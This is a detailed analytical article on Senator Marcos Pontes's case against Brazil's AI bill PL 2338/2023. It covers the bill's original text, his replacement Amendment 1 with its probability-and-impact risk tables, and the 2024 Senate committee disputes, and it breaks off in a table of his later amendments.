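# Marcos Pontes on Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023: his case for innovation and for a different risk-based law

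## The jurists' bill and Pontes's place in the Senate debate

PL 2338/2023 is a bill to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in Brazil. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023 from a draft that a commission of legal experts had finished the year before. The bill is risk-based, so the more harm a use of AI could cause, the heavier the duties on whoever supplies or operates it. It also gives rights to people affected by AI systems. The Senate passed a revised version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

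Senator Marcos Pontes argued that the bill would hold back Brazilian research and companies and make the country less competitive. He accepted regulating AI by risk but disagreed with the bill about how to classify the risks and who should do it. In November 2023 he submitted Amendment 1, a complete replacement text.

Pontes is an engineer and former air force pilot who in 2006 became the first Brazilian in space. He was science minister under President Jair Bolsonaro from January 2019 to March 2022, and in 2021 his ministry issued Brazil's national AI strategy. In Senado Federal's *6ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), the transcript of a hearing on AI and universities, he says he also started a programme of eight AI research centres with Fapesp, São Paulo's research funding agency. He has represented São Paulo in the Senate since 2023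 for the Liberal Party (PL). In "PL 2338/2023", the letters stand for *projeto de lei*, or bill.

### The commission of jurists

At the start of 2022, Congress was considering three AI bills. Two came from senators, PL 5051/2019 from Styvenson Valentim and PL 872/2021 from Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. The third, PL 21/2020, was the most important because the Chamber of Deputies had already passed it. Its author, the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had kept it short and principles-based, so that the law would set general aims and leave the changeable detail to regulators. Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who helped write the bill, explained this approach at a hearing on 25 October 2023, transcribed in Senado Federal's *10ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). She said that the aim had never been to rush into regulating, and that each sector's own authority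 would make the rules for AI in its field because the systems and their risks vary too much for one general rulebook.

On 17 February 2022, Pacheco set up a Senate commission at the suggestion of Senator Eduardo Gomes to draft a substitute text, an amendment that would replace all three bills in full. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the text. Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, described the eighteen members, all jurists, as leading specialists in civil and digital law.

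The commission heard from a more mixed group than its own members, though the engineers and companies it consulted had no vote on the text. Cueva's closing speech, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), lists twelve panels over four days in April and May 2022, followed by an international seminar in June. Speakers included the computer scientists Nina da Hora and Stuart Russell, and people from Google, IBM, Meta, the National Confederation of Industry and Brasscom, an association of technology companies. The commission also received 102 written submissions and had the Senate's advisers study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries.

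On 6 December 2022, the jurists delivered a report of more than 900 pages and a draft bill of a little over forty articles. Mendes stressed that their work was unanimous, according to the minutes of their last meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Thiago Sombra, another member, called the draft a starting point that Congress would have to debate and change. Bruno Bioni went further, arguing that protecting rights and encouraging innovation conflict only at first glance. Pacheco adopted this view in his justification for the bill, which states as its premise that there is no trade-off between fundamental rights and the creation of new economic value.

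### What the original bill contained

The original bill has 45 articles. It places its duties on suppliers, who develop AI systems for the market or for a service of their own, and on operators, who use AI systems for anything other than private, non-professional activity (article 4).

Articles 5 to 12 set out the rights of affected people. Before using a system, they have the right to know that it is automated, what it does and who operates it (article 7). They may ask for an explanation of a decision and must receive it within fifteen days, a deadline the supplier or operator may extend once (article 8). If a decision has relevant legal effects or significantly affects their interests, they may contest it (article 9) and ask for human review, unless review is provably impossible (article 10). A human must make the final decision where life, physical safety or irreversible harm is at stake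 (article 11). Article 12 forbids discriminatory systems, including those whose apparently neutral criteria disadvantage a particular group.

Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute for the study of competition and consumer law, objected in Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023) that a system at any level of risk triggers the same rights. Mattiuzzo thought this fit poorly with a law that is supposed to scale its burdens to risk. The objection is about half right. The rights to information and explanation apply at every risk level, but the rights to contest and to human review depend on how much a decision affects the person, which is a kind of scaling, though not by risk class.

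Classification begins with article 13, which requires every supplier to make a preliminary assessment of its system's risk before putting it on the market or into service, and to keep a record of the result. The authority may later reclassify the system. Because the supplier makes the assessment, article 13 does not create the regime that Affonso Parga Nina, the president of Brasscom, warned senators about, in which a regulator would make every educational application pass inspection before launch. Article 32 does let the authority write procedures for certifying high-risk systems, so some kind of licence could still have come later for that class.

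The bill prohibits uses of excessive risk. Article 14 names three:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways that endanger their own health or safety, or that go against the law's foundations;
- the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability to similar ends;
- illegitimate or disproportionate scoring of citizens by public bodies for access to goods, services and public policies.

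Article 15 restricts continuous remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition by police. Its use requires a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation tied to an individual criminal case. It is allowed only for prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, finding victims or missing people, and responding to crimes in progress.

Article 17 lists fourteen high-risk uses, which are permitted but carry the heaviest duties. They include safety devices in critical infrastructure, education, recruitment and the management of workers, access to essential services, credit scoring, emergency dispatch, the courts, health care, biometric identification, several kinds of police work, border control, and self-driving vehicles that could injure someone. Under article 18, the authority updates the lists of excessive-risk and high-risk uses, and a use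 can be added if it meets any one of nine criteria. One criterion is that a system could have a negative effect on rights or on the use of a service, which could describe a great deal of software. Before updating the lists, the authority must consult the sector's regulator, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. The article has no procedure for removing a use.

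The categories are wide, and two witnesses gave examples of what might fall into them. Luciano Vieira de Araújo, a professor at the University of São Paulo, described a free online course on Brazil's new public procurement law, with more than 25,000 people enrolled. His team wanted to use AI to bring students with very different backgrounds up to the same level. He expected the bill to treat this as high risk, and he was probably right, because article 17 covers education and professional training, "including" systems for admission and for assessing students, which leaves room for other uses. The entry for the administration of justice is just as broad, and Tauk counted 64 AI systems in the Brazilian courts, most of them for sorting and grouping cases.

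Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems must document them, log their operation automatically, test them, check the data for bias and make human oversight possible (article 20). They must also produce an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the system's risks, benefits and measures against harm (articles 22 to 26). The people who write the assessment must be functionally independent and update it throughout the system's life. For effects that are hard to reverse, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence (article 24). The assessment's conclusions are public, except for trade secrets.

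Civil liability also depends on the risk class. Under article 27, suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems are liable for damage even if they were not at fault, each in proportion to its part in causing it. For other systems, the bill presumes fault and the defendant has to disprove it. Under article 28, defendants are not liable if they prove that the damage came solely from the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond their control. Araújo thought the volunteer teachers on his course would quit rather than risk being held liable.

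The government would designate a "competent authority" to apply the law (article 32). This central body could issue rules and impose penalties, but it would have to coordinate with the sector regulators and keep a permanent forum with them (articles 33 and 34). It could set lighter conditions for small companies and startups. Penalties would range from a warning to a permanent ban on developing or operating a system. A company could be fined up to 2% of its group's Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per violation (article 36).

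The bill has fewer measures to encourage innovation. The authority may approve regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a company may test a product under relaxed rules, though participants stay liable for harm to others (articles 38 to 41). Article 42 creates a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Research institutions, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries may copy works for this purpose if the copying does not compete with the works' normal exploitation or unjustifiably harm the owners' interests. Others may do so too if they had lawful access to the works and do not communicate them to the public.

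The bill had no general exemption for scientific research. It required a preliminary assessment only before a system was put on the market or into service, so a laboratory would not have needed one for a system that never left the lab. But the general governance measures, on matters such as data management and security, applied from a system's "initial conception" (article 19), which gave researchers at least some reason to worry about the bill.

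### The CTIA and the hearings of 2023

In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, with 120 days to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report. Carlos Viana was its president and Pontes its vice-president. Gomes, who belongs to the same party as Pontes, became rapporteur.

The committee held public hearings in October and November, and Pontes later said that he had chaired most of them. He certainly chaired those on 18, 24 and 25 October. On 26 October Gomes had to open the session while the committee waited for Pontes. Few other senators came that day. Senado Federal's minutes list eleven absentees, including Viana and the senators who had introduced two of the three older bills. Pontes thus heard far more of the evidence than most of the colleagues who would vote on the bill.

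Pontes had requested the hearing of 18 October to hear from universities and research institutes. Antonio Augusto de Aragão Rocha of the Fluminense Federal University asked the senators to regulate particular applications rather than the development of methods, since the same method can be harmful in one setting and useful in another. Otherwise, he said, Brazil would go on paying royalties for other countries' technology. Lisandro Granville of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul feared that a law meant to protect citizens from AI's final effects could freeze investment in research. Neither of them named an article of the bill that would have these effects. Fábio Borges de Oliveira, who directed the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, said that Brazil's data protection law had not stopped his data from leaking and that this bill, as it stood, would not do its job either.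 André de Carvalho of the University of São Paulo was calmer, and told the senators that a correct law would let the country draw far more benefit than harm from AI.

Pontes opened that hearing by naming four perspectives from which the committee was studying AI: the science, its applications, the consequences for people's lives and, "finally", the law. A week later he applied this to the bill. According to Senado Federal's transcript of 25 October, he said that everything the committee had done started from a study by a group of jurists. He called their work praiseworthy but said the senators needed "not only the legal perspective" but also those of the people who develop the technology, apply it and live with its effects. This mild complaint is fair about who wrote the draft, but it overlooks much of the jurists' consultation with others. Brasscom, for example, had spoken to them in 2022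 before it returned to the Senate in 2023.

Pontes said the law had to strike a balance, flexible enough for science and business but firm enough to protect people. In his justification, Pacheco denies that these aims conflict. If he is right, a strict rule may not hinder innovation and may even help it by making the law predictable. On Pontes's view, each rule hinders innovation somewhat, and someone has to ask whether the protection justifies that.

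On 25 October he concluded from this that there was no hurry, quoting an old teacher's advice to measure ten times and make the thing once. He said a detailed law could be out of date the day after it passed. He compared AI to an unfamiliar plant that might bear many kinds of fruit, some of them poisonous, and said that fencing it in too early could mean losing the good ones. He therefore wanted a flexible law based on principles, which is close to the idea behind PL 21/2020. He also doubted that a learning system could explain its conclusions as a person can, which would make article 8 hard to apply in practice. He agreed with Tauk that the debate had focused too much on the dangers.

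Pontes's most concrete proposal was for Brazil's existing agencies, such as those for telecommunications and medicines, to each open an AI department and regulate their own field. Together they could form a council to review how the law was working. He considered a single regulator for every sector "practically unworkable" because each field has its own detailed problems.

Miriam Wimmer had answered much of this the day before, in Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). Wimmer was a director of the national data protection authority, the ANPD, and had sat on the commission of jurists. She thought it almost a mistake to set centralised against decentralised models. Sector agencies would keep their powers and could write their own AI rules, while a central authority would give the final interpretation of the general law, so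 that companies and citizens did not face conflicting readings. She said the ANPD already worked this way with data protection and considered itself capable of the wider role. The agency had an interest in that answer, but the original bill supports her main point, since article 34 keeps the sector regulators in place. She and Pontes differed on who would have the last word. His council left that open, and it is hard to see which existing agency would have taken on recruitment software or facial recognition by the police.

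## Pontes's replacement text of November 2023

Pontes presented Amendment 1 on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after the committee's last hearing of the year. He later said that many people had written it, drawing on the hearings. The amendment has 22 articles, compared with 45 in the original bill, and relies more on general principles. Gomes described it chapter by chapter in his June 2024 report, which appears in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024). A law firm's short summary, Campos Thomaz Advogados' *Amendment*, lists the main changes from the original bill.

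### What Amendment 1 contained

The first two chapters set out definitions, aims and principles, including the protection of personal data and the "human species". Chapter III would require the federal government to fund AI research and professional training, start an advanced cybersecurity programme and set targets in both fields. Pontes admitted in July 2024 that Gomes's new text was better than his own at encouraging development.

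The biggest change is in how the law classifies systems. The original bill relies on a list of high-risk uses. Amendment 1 instead assesses how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The resulting risk level determines what developers and operators must do.

Civil liability also depends on the level of risk, and according to Campos Thomaz it extends to users as well as developers and operators. The original bill left out people who use AI privately. Including users makes sense where a careless user caused the damage, but it could also make someone who trusted a faulty product share liability with the company that sold it.

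Pontes's text was stricter than the jurists' in two places. It would have required AI-generated content to carry a watermark identifying it as such. Senator Vanderlan Cardoso proposed a similar rule in April 2024, and Gomes adopted Cardoso's version.

The other new duty would require developers to notify the authority when they begin developing an AI system, and later to share their assessment reports with it. A startup often tries several ideas and drops most of them, and under Amendment 1 it would have to report each one before it knew whether it had a product. If the notice were a short online form, filing it would take little effort, but the authority would still hold records of every company's plans and have to keep them confidential. Campos Thomaz mention no exemption for small companies or university laboratories.

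The duty to give notice at the start of development, before there are any effects, is hard to reconcile with what Pontes said about regulation in general. At the committee's meeting of 18 June 2024, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), he told his colleagues that a law cannot regulate the development of a technology, only its effects.

The federal government would name a competent authority to enforce the law throughout the country, and a National Council on Artificial Intelligence (CNIA) would guide and supervise the development and use of AI. A month earlier, Pontes had called a single regulator for every sector practically unworkable, so the central authority looks like a concession. At a hearing on 1 July 2024, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), he said the ANPD would coordinate, and representatives in each sector would apply the law's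 principles without contradicting the sector's own rules. Wimmer had described a similar arrangement to the committee in October 2023.

He also wanted three councils, for data protection, AI and cybersecurity, and pointed out that the ANPD already had such a council. The agency wanted a leading role, arguing in *PL 2338* (2024), its proposals to the committee in May of that year, that the right it protects extends across both public and private life. According to LGPD Brasil, a data protection website, a speaker at a hearing Pontes attended gave the more practical reason that many of the bill's high-risk uses, such as employment, border control and health, involve personal data. That reason is weaker for uses such as controlling a power grid. Amendment 1 left the choice of authority to the government, so it did not guarantee the ANPD the role Pontes wanted for it.

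### What it removed

Amendment 1 dropped the chapter on the rights of affected people and the copyright exception for text and data mining.

Besides granting rights to information, explanation and human review, the chapter on rights banned discrimination. In a memo on the original bill, Campos Thomaz Advogados (2023) lists the grounds: geographic origin, race, colour or ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, socioeconomic class, age, disability, religion and political opinion. A system could still treat groups differently with a reasonable and legitimate justification.

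Removing the chapter helps companies and public bodies that use AI to make large numbers of decisions about people, because they would not need staff to answer requests for explanation or review contested decisions. It hurts the people affected, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening program or a family that loses a benefit. They would still have some protection under Brazil's data protection law, which lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data but does not guarantee that a human will do the review. Amendment 1 also includes principles for protecting people, but these do not set deadlines or specify whom an applicant should ask.

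Without the copyright exception, anyone who wanted to copy works for automated analysis would have to rely on existing copyright law or get permission. This would benefit musicians, publishers and newspapers, who could more easily refuse or charge. In an April 2024 letter published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024), organisations representing them asked senators to add provisions securing the rights of creators and performers, and warned that artists, academics and journalists could otherwise lose their rights.

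The losers include the Brazilian researchers and startups that Pontes wanted to help. A large foreign company can pay for licences or train its models in a country with looser rules, but a university laboratory in São Paulo has fewer options.

Pontes is known to have given only a general reason for the two removals. On 18 June 2024 he said that he had taken out the more restrictive parts of the original bill, judging them by three aims: Brazil should be free to develop AI, it should be free to use it, and the law should reduce the risks to citizens. Removing the rights chapter serves the first two aims but works against the third. His reason does not explain why he removed the copyright exception, which gave AI developers a permission and did not restrict them.

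### Risk tables outside the statute

Pontes made his fullest case for this design in June and July 2024, when the committee was already debating Gomes's text. He wanted what he called a "living" law, because a use that is high risk today may be low risk tomorrow, and vice versa. He argued that a classification written into the law would soon be wrong, and that Congress could not amend it every year.

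On 1 July he suggested that the statute should contain only what will not change in five or ten years, such as the principle that developers should build in cybersecurity from the beginning of a project. The risk level of a particular use can change in that time, so he wanted to keep it outside the statute, in tables of probability and impact that a council would update periodically. The council's members would come from the regulatory agencies, civil society, business, universities and the scientific community.

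Pontes drew the method from his own career, which he said included more than thirty years of investigating and preventing accidents. He described that work as identifying a situation, its impact and its probability, classifying the risk by objective criteria, and then deciding whether to reduce, eliminate or transfer it. He wanted objective criteria in the AI law as well, because subjective ones would leave companies unsure of their legal position and discourage investment. This is a fair criticism of the original bill, since two careful officials could easily disagree about whether a program meets the bill's broadest criterion, a possible negative effect on people's rights.

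His argument about obsolete lists is less convincing, because Article 18 of the original bill let the authority update them. Viana, the committee's president, disliked that power and proposed in December 2023 to delete the article. Gomes rejected the proposal, arguing, much as Pontes might have, that new applications of AI appear faster than Congress can legislate. The news site Brasil de Fato reported in late 2024 that supporters of the bill also thought updates by regulators would keep the law from going out of date. Pontes's complaint does hold for removals, because without a procedure for them, a use that had become safe might stay on the list for years.

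The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should do the updating. The original bill gives the job to the authority, while Pontes gives it to a council that includes some of the affected parties. Such a council would know more about the technology, but the companies on it would have a say in their own obligations. Much would depend on how many seats each group had. The Senate's record of Pacheco's bill lists seven witnesses at the 1 July hearing on risk classification, five of whom represented companies or business associations. A council with that balance would have had trouble persuading people that its tables were neutral.

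Frequent updates could also unsettle the investors Pontes wanted to reassure. Patricia Peck, a lawyer on the National Cybersecurity Committee, largely agreed with him at the July hearing. She thought the law should set parameters for risk and avoid naming technologies. Her example was the ban on live biometric identification in Gomes's text. Its exceptions dealt mainly with public security, so schools, banks and shopping centres could not tell whether they could keep using facial recognition for their own protection.

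But Peck also worried about reclassification under Gomes's text. She said that investments in AI are large and take years to pay off, and that a system moved to a higher class brings its owner new costs or may even become illegal. The worry applies at least as much to tables that a council is supposed to revise regularly, unless the law gives companies time to adapt.

### AI that reads mammograms

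In a 2024 interview with the news site Congresso em Foco, Pontes said that Brazil would see no more development of AI for health if the law treated everything in health as high risk, as the original bill did. He thought it ridiculous that this would apply even to a system that analyzes mammograms so that a doctor can make a decision.

He was right about the classification. Article 17 of Pacheco's original bill covers applications in health, including those that assist with diagnosis, so a system that reads mammograms would be high risk even if a doctor checked every image. The developer would have all the duties of that class and would be liable for harm even without fault.

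A table of probability and impact needs more information about how the hospital uses the system. For example, the council could score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, treating a result of 15 or more as high risk, 8 to 14 as medium and anything lower as low. This scale and the scores below are illustrative and do not come from Amendment 1.

| Use of AI | Impact | Probability | Result | Level |
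|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| It marks suspicious areas, and a doctor reads every mammogram | 5 | 2 | 10 | Medium |
| It selects the mammograms that a doctor will read | 5 | 3 | 15 | High |
| It schedules the appointments | 2 | 3 | 6 | Low |

The impact is 5 in the first two rows because a missed cancer can kill. The table separates uses that the original bill groups together, since software for scheduling clinic appointments is arguably also an application in health. Scheduling software would have been a better example for Pontes than mammograms, where the possible harm is so serious.

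The result depends heavily on the probability, though. If doctors begin to trust the system and look less carefully at the images, the first use might rate a 3 for probability, which would make it high risk. Aviation accident investigators can base such estimates on decades of records. For a new diagnostic system, there may be little data besides the developer's own trials, and the developer has an interest in a low number. Pontes's criteria are objective only if reliable data are available to apply them.

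Pontes greatly overstates the original bill's effect when he claims it would have ended health AI development in Brazil. The bill permitted high-risk systems, and developers could leave the preliminary assessment until launch. Hospitals would want testing, documentation and human oversight for a diagnostic tool anyway, and the health regulator, Anvisa, already treats such software as a medical device. Under the bill, the authority could also have set lighter conditions for startups.

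Liability without fault is a more serious problem for a small company, because damages for a single missed cancer could exceed its yearly income. Together with the cost of an independent impact assessment, this risk might well have driven some developers out of the field or into larger firms. ABES (2023), the association of Brazilian software companies, argued the point more cautiously in the same month as Amendment 1. It warned that the bill's strict liability and penalties had "enormous potential" to drive away research, and cited medical models that use data on Brazil's biomes and animals as one example of what the country could develop. Neither ABES in its warning nor Pontes in his interview estimated the cost.

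Gomes's report partly supports Pontes, citing medical diagnosis as a field where human supervision generally keeps the risk under satisfactory control. Yet the version of Gomes's text that Congresso em Foco described still tied high risk to particular applications, including health diagnosis.

### The reply from rights groups

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than fifty Brazilian digital rights organisations, wanted the opposite design. Its *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for the Chamber of Deputies, defends a list of risks in the law, duties proportionate to those risks and a compulsory preliminary assessment. The argument for a list is that it provides certainty. A hospital can read the law before it buys a system and know which duties apply, and so can a patient. If a council keeps the classification in separate tables, both have to find the current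 version, and a company that dislikes its risk level can lobby the council to change it.

This is in some tension with the coalition's own doubts about risk categories. In a submission to the Senate with other rights groups, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) objected that the categories do not account for violations already taking place, and asked senators to restore part of the original high-risk list. It cites a report on schools in Paraná where facial recognition monitors emotions. A pupil in one of those schools already has grounds for complaint, however likely a council might judge later harm to be.

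Before Pontes wrote his amendment, Coalizão Direitos na Rede had made a related point about discrimination in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023). It wrote that AI will entrench existing discrimination unless developers take responsibility for diversity and transparency from the design stage. An average score can hide this kind of harm. A mammogram system that works well for most women but badly for a group that was scarce in its training data could still score medium overall.

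Suppose the AI and the doctor both miss a woman's cancer. The medium risk score may have been reasonable for patients as a whole, but she would still want to know that AI had read her scan and why it found nothing. The original bill would have entitled her to that information at every level of risk. Under Amendment 1 she could claim damages, but she would lose the right to an explanation that might help her prove the claim.

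Pontes could have kept the chapter on rights while replacing the lists with tables of probability and impact and using them to set the duties of developers and operators. This objection is therefore not an argument against the risk tables themselves.

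## His warnings about haste, companies and research in 2024

On 24 April 2024 Gomes presented a preliminary version of his substitute text to the CTIA and gave the public two weeks to comment. He submitted a formal report in June, and Viana, the committee's president, wanted a vote before Congress's July recess. Pontes argued throughout that there was no need to hurry. He thought Gomes's text was better than the jurists' but could still drive away companies and hold back research.

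He judged it by the same three tests he had applied to the original bill: freedom to develop AI, freedom to use it, and less risk to citizens. In Senado Federal's *16ª* (2024), the transcript of the 18 June meeting, he linked the freedom to use AI to national competitiveness, since companies in every sector would use it.

### A text at 60 out of 100

In his interview with Congresso em Foco, after the July vote fell through, Pontes said that if the original bill was 0 and the ideal substitute text was 100, Gomes's text had reached 60. The site added the word "ideal" in brackets, so Pontes may have meant his own Amendment 1. His main complaint was still the list of high-risk uses.

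Opening the hearing of 1 July, transcribed in Senado Federal's *17ª* (2024), Pontes said he preferred the text's support for innovation, including its regulatory sandboxes, to that of Amendment 1. The June version had a separate chapter on innovation and provided for different criteria for startups and small companies. It also amended the law on the national science fund to give AI priority, which could matter more to a university laboratory than any exemption.

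Gomes had also replaced the original bill's liability rules with those of the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code. High risk would no longer automatically bring liability without fault. But a startup that sold a defective product to consumers could still be liable without fault, because the consumer code generally imposes such liability already.

ITS Rio, a research institute on technology and society, was less impressed by the April version. In its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), submitted to Gomes's office, the institute complained that the text had almost nothing on how to support innovation. Regulators could authorise sandboxes but did not have to, whereas the EU's AI Act obliges each member state to set up at least one. ITS Rio wanted a similar duty in Brazil, with easier access for startups. Without that duty, a startup might have no sandbox in its field. Pontes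 was talking about the June version, which may partly explain the difference.

### The dispute over more hearings

On 18 June Pontes asked for five more public hearings before the vote. Viana, who was losing patience, said he had been trying for three weeks to get the report delivered, and that groups which had already taken part in the hearings and sent in forty amendments now wanted to send forty or fifty more.

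Fabiano Contarato, a senator from the governing Workers' Party, counted ten hearings, more than eighty guests and two extensions of the committee's deadline. He said that a text covering every nuance would never be finished, and that both the full Senate and the Chamber would still debate the bill. Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, accepted a little more time but wanted the committee to vote before the recess because he feared that a much weaker bill would otherwise prevail.

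Pontes replied to Contarato that the 2023 hearings had dealt with the original bill, and that Gomes's text was so different that the people who had spoken there no longer knew where they stood. The committee approved Pontes's request.

Gomes accepted it with some irritation. He said he could understand late comments from people who had not had a chance to speak, but many of the demands came from people who had had every chance. He said anyone who wanted no regulation should say so openly, and recalled that gas lighting companies had once campaigned against electricity with cartoons of people being electrocuted.

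Viana then asked Pontes to cut the five hearings to three to speed things up. Those three took place on 1, 2 and 3 July. On 9 July Viana told the committee that it had held all five, but the Senate's record of Pacheco's bill lists only three by then. A fourth, on self-regulation, followed on 4 September, and the record shows no fifth.

The hearings included speakers who were not Pontes's allies. On 2 July the committee heard from Reporters Without Borders, a trade union federation and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. The next day the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat appeared alongside Google and the banks' federation.

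Gomes read a revised report on 4 July, and on 9 July Viana called off the vote so that senators could study it. According to Senado Federal's *21ª* (2024), the transcript of that meeting, Pontes congratulated him but admitted to some reservations. He said the discussion could not become an "infinite loop". This makes it hard to accuse him of simply trying to kill the bill, although he was happy enough with the delay when he spoke to Congresso em Foco.

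Some evidence suggests that the extra time was useful. Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer, testified in September that each new version of the text had improved on the last (Senado Federal, *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024). He still found the bill stricter than the EU's law in places, perhaps because it had copied European duties without the exceptions.

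### Would companies leave?

Pontes told the committee on 18 June that Europe tended to restrict commercial uses of AI and the United States tended to allow them, and he asked where his colleagues thought AI companies would go. He said that technology companies can move very easily and that the loss of jobs and tax revenue would be almost irreversible. In July he added that Brazil would end up buying its software from abroad. Izalci Lucas, a senator from the same party, was thinking of startups when he warned that young programmers could do the same work over the internet from another country.

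Moving abroad would not help a company much if its customers were in Brazil. A Brazilian employer that screened job applicants with AI would have its own duties wherever the developer was based, and would want a supplier that could help it meet them. The argument that companies would leave is stronger for exporters and for research jobs. Pontes did not name a company that planned to leave or estimate how many might.

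ITS Rio described a more likely kind of damage, in which companies stay in Brazil but fewer of them are small and independent. Citing the impact study for the EU's law, it put the cost of compliance for high-risk uses at 4 to 5% of the available investment. A startup with R$2 million to invest would spend R$80,000 to R$100,000 on compliance. ITS Rio also counted more than twenty duties in the April text for uses that were not high risk. A large company can spread such costs over many products, but a startup may decide to sell itself to a large company, and a university project may never start.

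Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) published a general reply to Pontes's side a year later in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. Bioni and Mendes are jurists, and Virgilio Almeida is a former secretary for information technology policy at the science ministry. Their article, *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, rejected the idea that regulation kills innovation. They argued that regulation encourages responsible innovation by giving companies legal certainty, and that the burden would depend on how the AI is used. AI that controls irrigation on a farm would not need an impact assessment, while a system that decides who receives social assistance would have to meet stronger requirements.

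Their main example is Pix, Brazil's popular instant payment system, which the central bank developed with financial institutions in a heavily regulated market. Pix shows that regulation and innovation can go together. But the central bank also built and runs the system, and an AI law would not create anything comparable. Bioni and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they ask the Chamber to add funding for research, shared data for training AI and a stronger role for the competition authority. They expect innovation to come from the rules and public support together, which is a weaker claim than saying that the rules impose no burden.

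### The risk of not using AI

One of Pontes's favourite arguments was that "it is riskier not to use AI than to use it". He explained it most fully at the meeting of 24 April, recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). He argued that other countries will develop AI whatever Brazil does, so a country that holds back will fall behind and depend on foreign technology. In his view, it will also be worse at protecting its citizens, because people can reduce a technology's risks only if they understand how it is designed and operates.

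Both points are reasonable, but Gomes's text allowed nearly every use of AI, so the choice was whether to attach certain duties to its use. Senator Vanderlan Cardoso made the argument more precisely in his Amendment 30, which would have required regulation to encourage AI wherever it reduced risk or harm compared with other systems. A hospital could have invoked that rule for a program that found more cancers than doctors did alone. Gomes rejected the amendment and gave no reason in his report.

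Pontes's point about understanding AI also supports some of the duties he disliked. An algorithmic impact assessment is one way for a developer to find out what its system does to people, and others can learn from the assessment if the developer publishes it.

### Banks, hospitals and existing rules

Pontes also told Congresso em Foco that delaying the law would not put the population at risk. He said the most complex sectors, such as banking and health, already had compliance rules stricter than the proposed law, and that large companies had their own compliance departments.

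If that is true, the law would cost banks and hospitals little, so they are poor examples of businesses it would harm. Gomes also saw their position differently, saying on 4 July in Senado Federal's *20ª* (2024) that health and finance were among the sectors suffering from the lack of a law. He said they were using AI to improve their services, but in a kind of "clandestinity".

The argument leaves out fields without a strong regulator, such as recruitment software. Gomes's report gave the job of filling these gaps to the ANPD, which would coordinate the SIA, the proposed system of AI regulators. A small company that sells recruitment software may also lack a compliance department, so Pontes's reassurance is weakest for the startups he most wanted to help.

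### Following the bus

Pontes argued that Brazil should let other countries pass AI laws first, so that it could copy what worked and avoid what failed. He compared this to driving at night on the BR-101, a road in Espírito Santo that used to be full of bends and potholes. In fog he would let a bus overtake him and then follow 50 or 100 metres behind, because its driver knew the way. He told Congresso em Foco that there was no advantage in being first, and that ideally the United Nations would set general guidelines for each country to adapt.

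Rogério Carvalho, another Workers' Party senator, replied on 9 July that Brazil had missed many chances to leap ahead in technology, and that whoever moved first could make up for lost time. He added that people improve a law by putting it into practice. Viana expected to have to revise the law within about two years. Gomes observed that two years, the time already spent on the bill, is a very long time in technology.

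Pontes wrongly told the committee in June that Europe had brought in its AI law and then had to withdraw it because it did not work for several sectors. The EU had given its AI Act final approval the month before, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

Later events gave Pontes's warnings more support. Most of the EU's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Courtney Lang, who represented an international association of technology companies at the September 2024 hearing, had pointed out that the Commission also still had to give companies practical examples of what counted as high risk. A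 country legislating later could learn from this to publish its guidance before its rules take effect.

Brazil would have learned much less about whether the duties work. Even on the original timetable, Europe would have had only four months' experience of them by December 2026. Pontes never said how long Brazil should wait, and his method could easily have meant waiting until 2028 or later. Meanwhile, Brazilian employers and public bodies would have gone on using AI without a general law.

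The EU may also be an imperfect guide. Bioni and colleagues say that the Senate's final version relies more on existing sector agencies and is less prescriptive than the European law. To the extent that they are right, Brazil would not know how its own system worked until it tried it.

### The fourteen later amendments

Pontes submitted twelve amendments to Gomes's text on 18 June and two more on 3 July. With Amendment 1, they make up the fifteen counted by Congresso em Foco, which reported that many of them would loosen restrictions on research and development. On 4 July Gomes went through the fourteen by subject, without reading out their wording, and recommended rejecting them all. In December, however, he accepted some of them wholly or partly. The third column below gives the likely effect of looser rules on each subject.

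| Amendments | Subject | Likely effect on a laboratory or startup | Gomes's reply on 4 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62, 67, 71 | Scope, principles and definitions | More experiments could fall outside the law | The law needs its full breadth to protect rights |
| 59, 60 | Rights of affected people, human supervision | A startup would have fewer requests to answer and fewer decisions to check | The text had already trimmed these rights |
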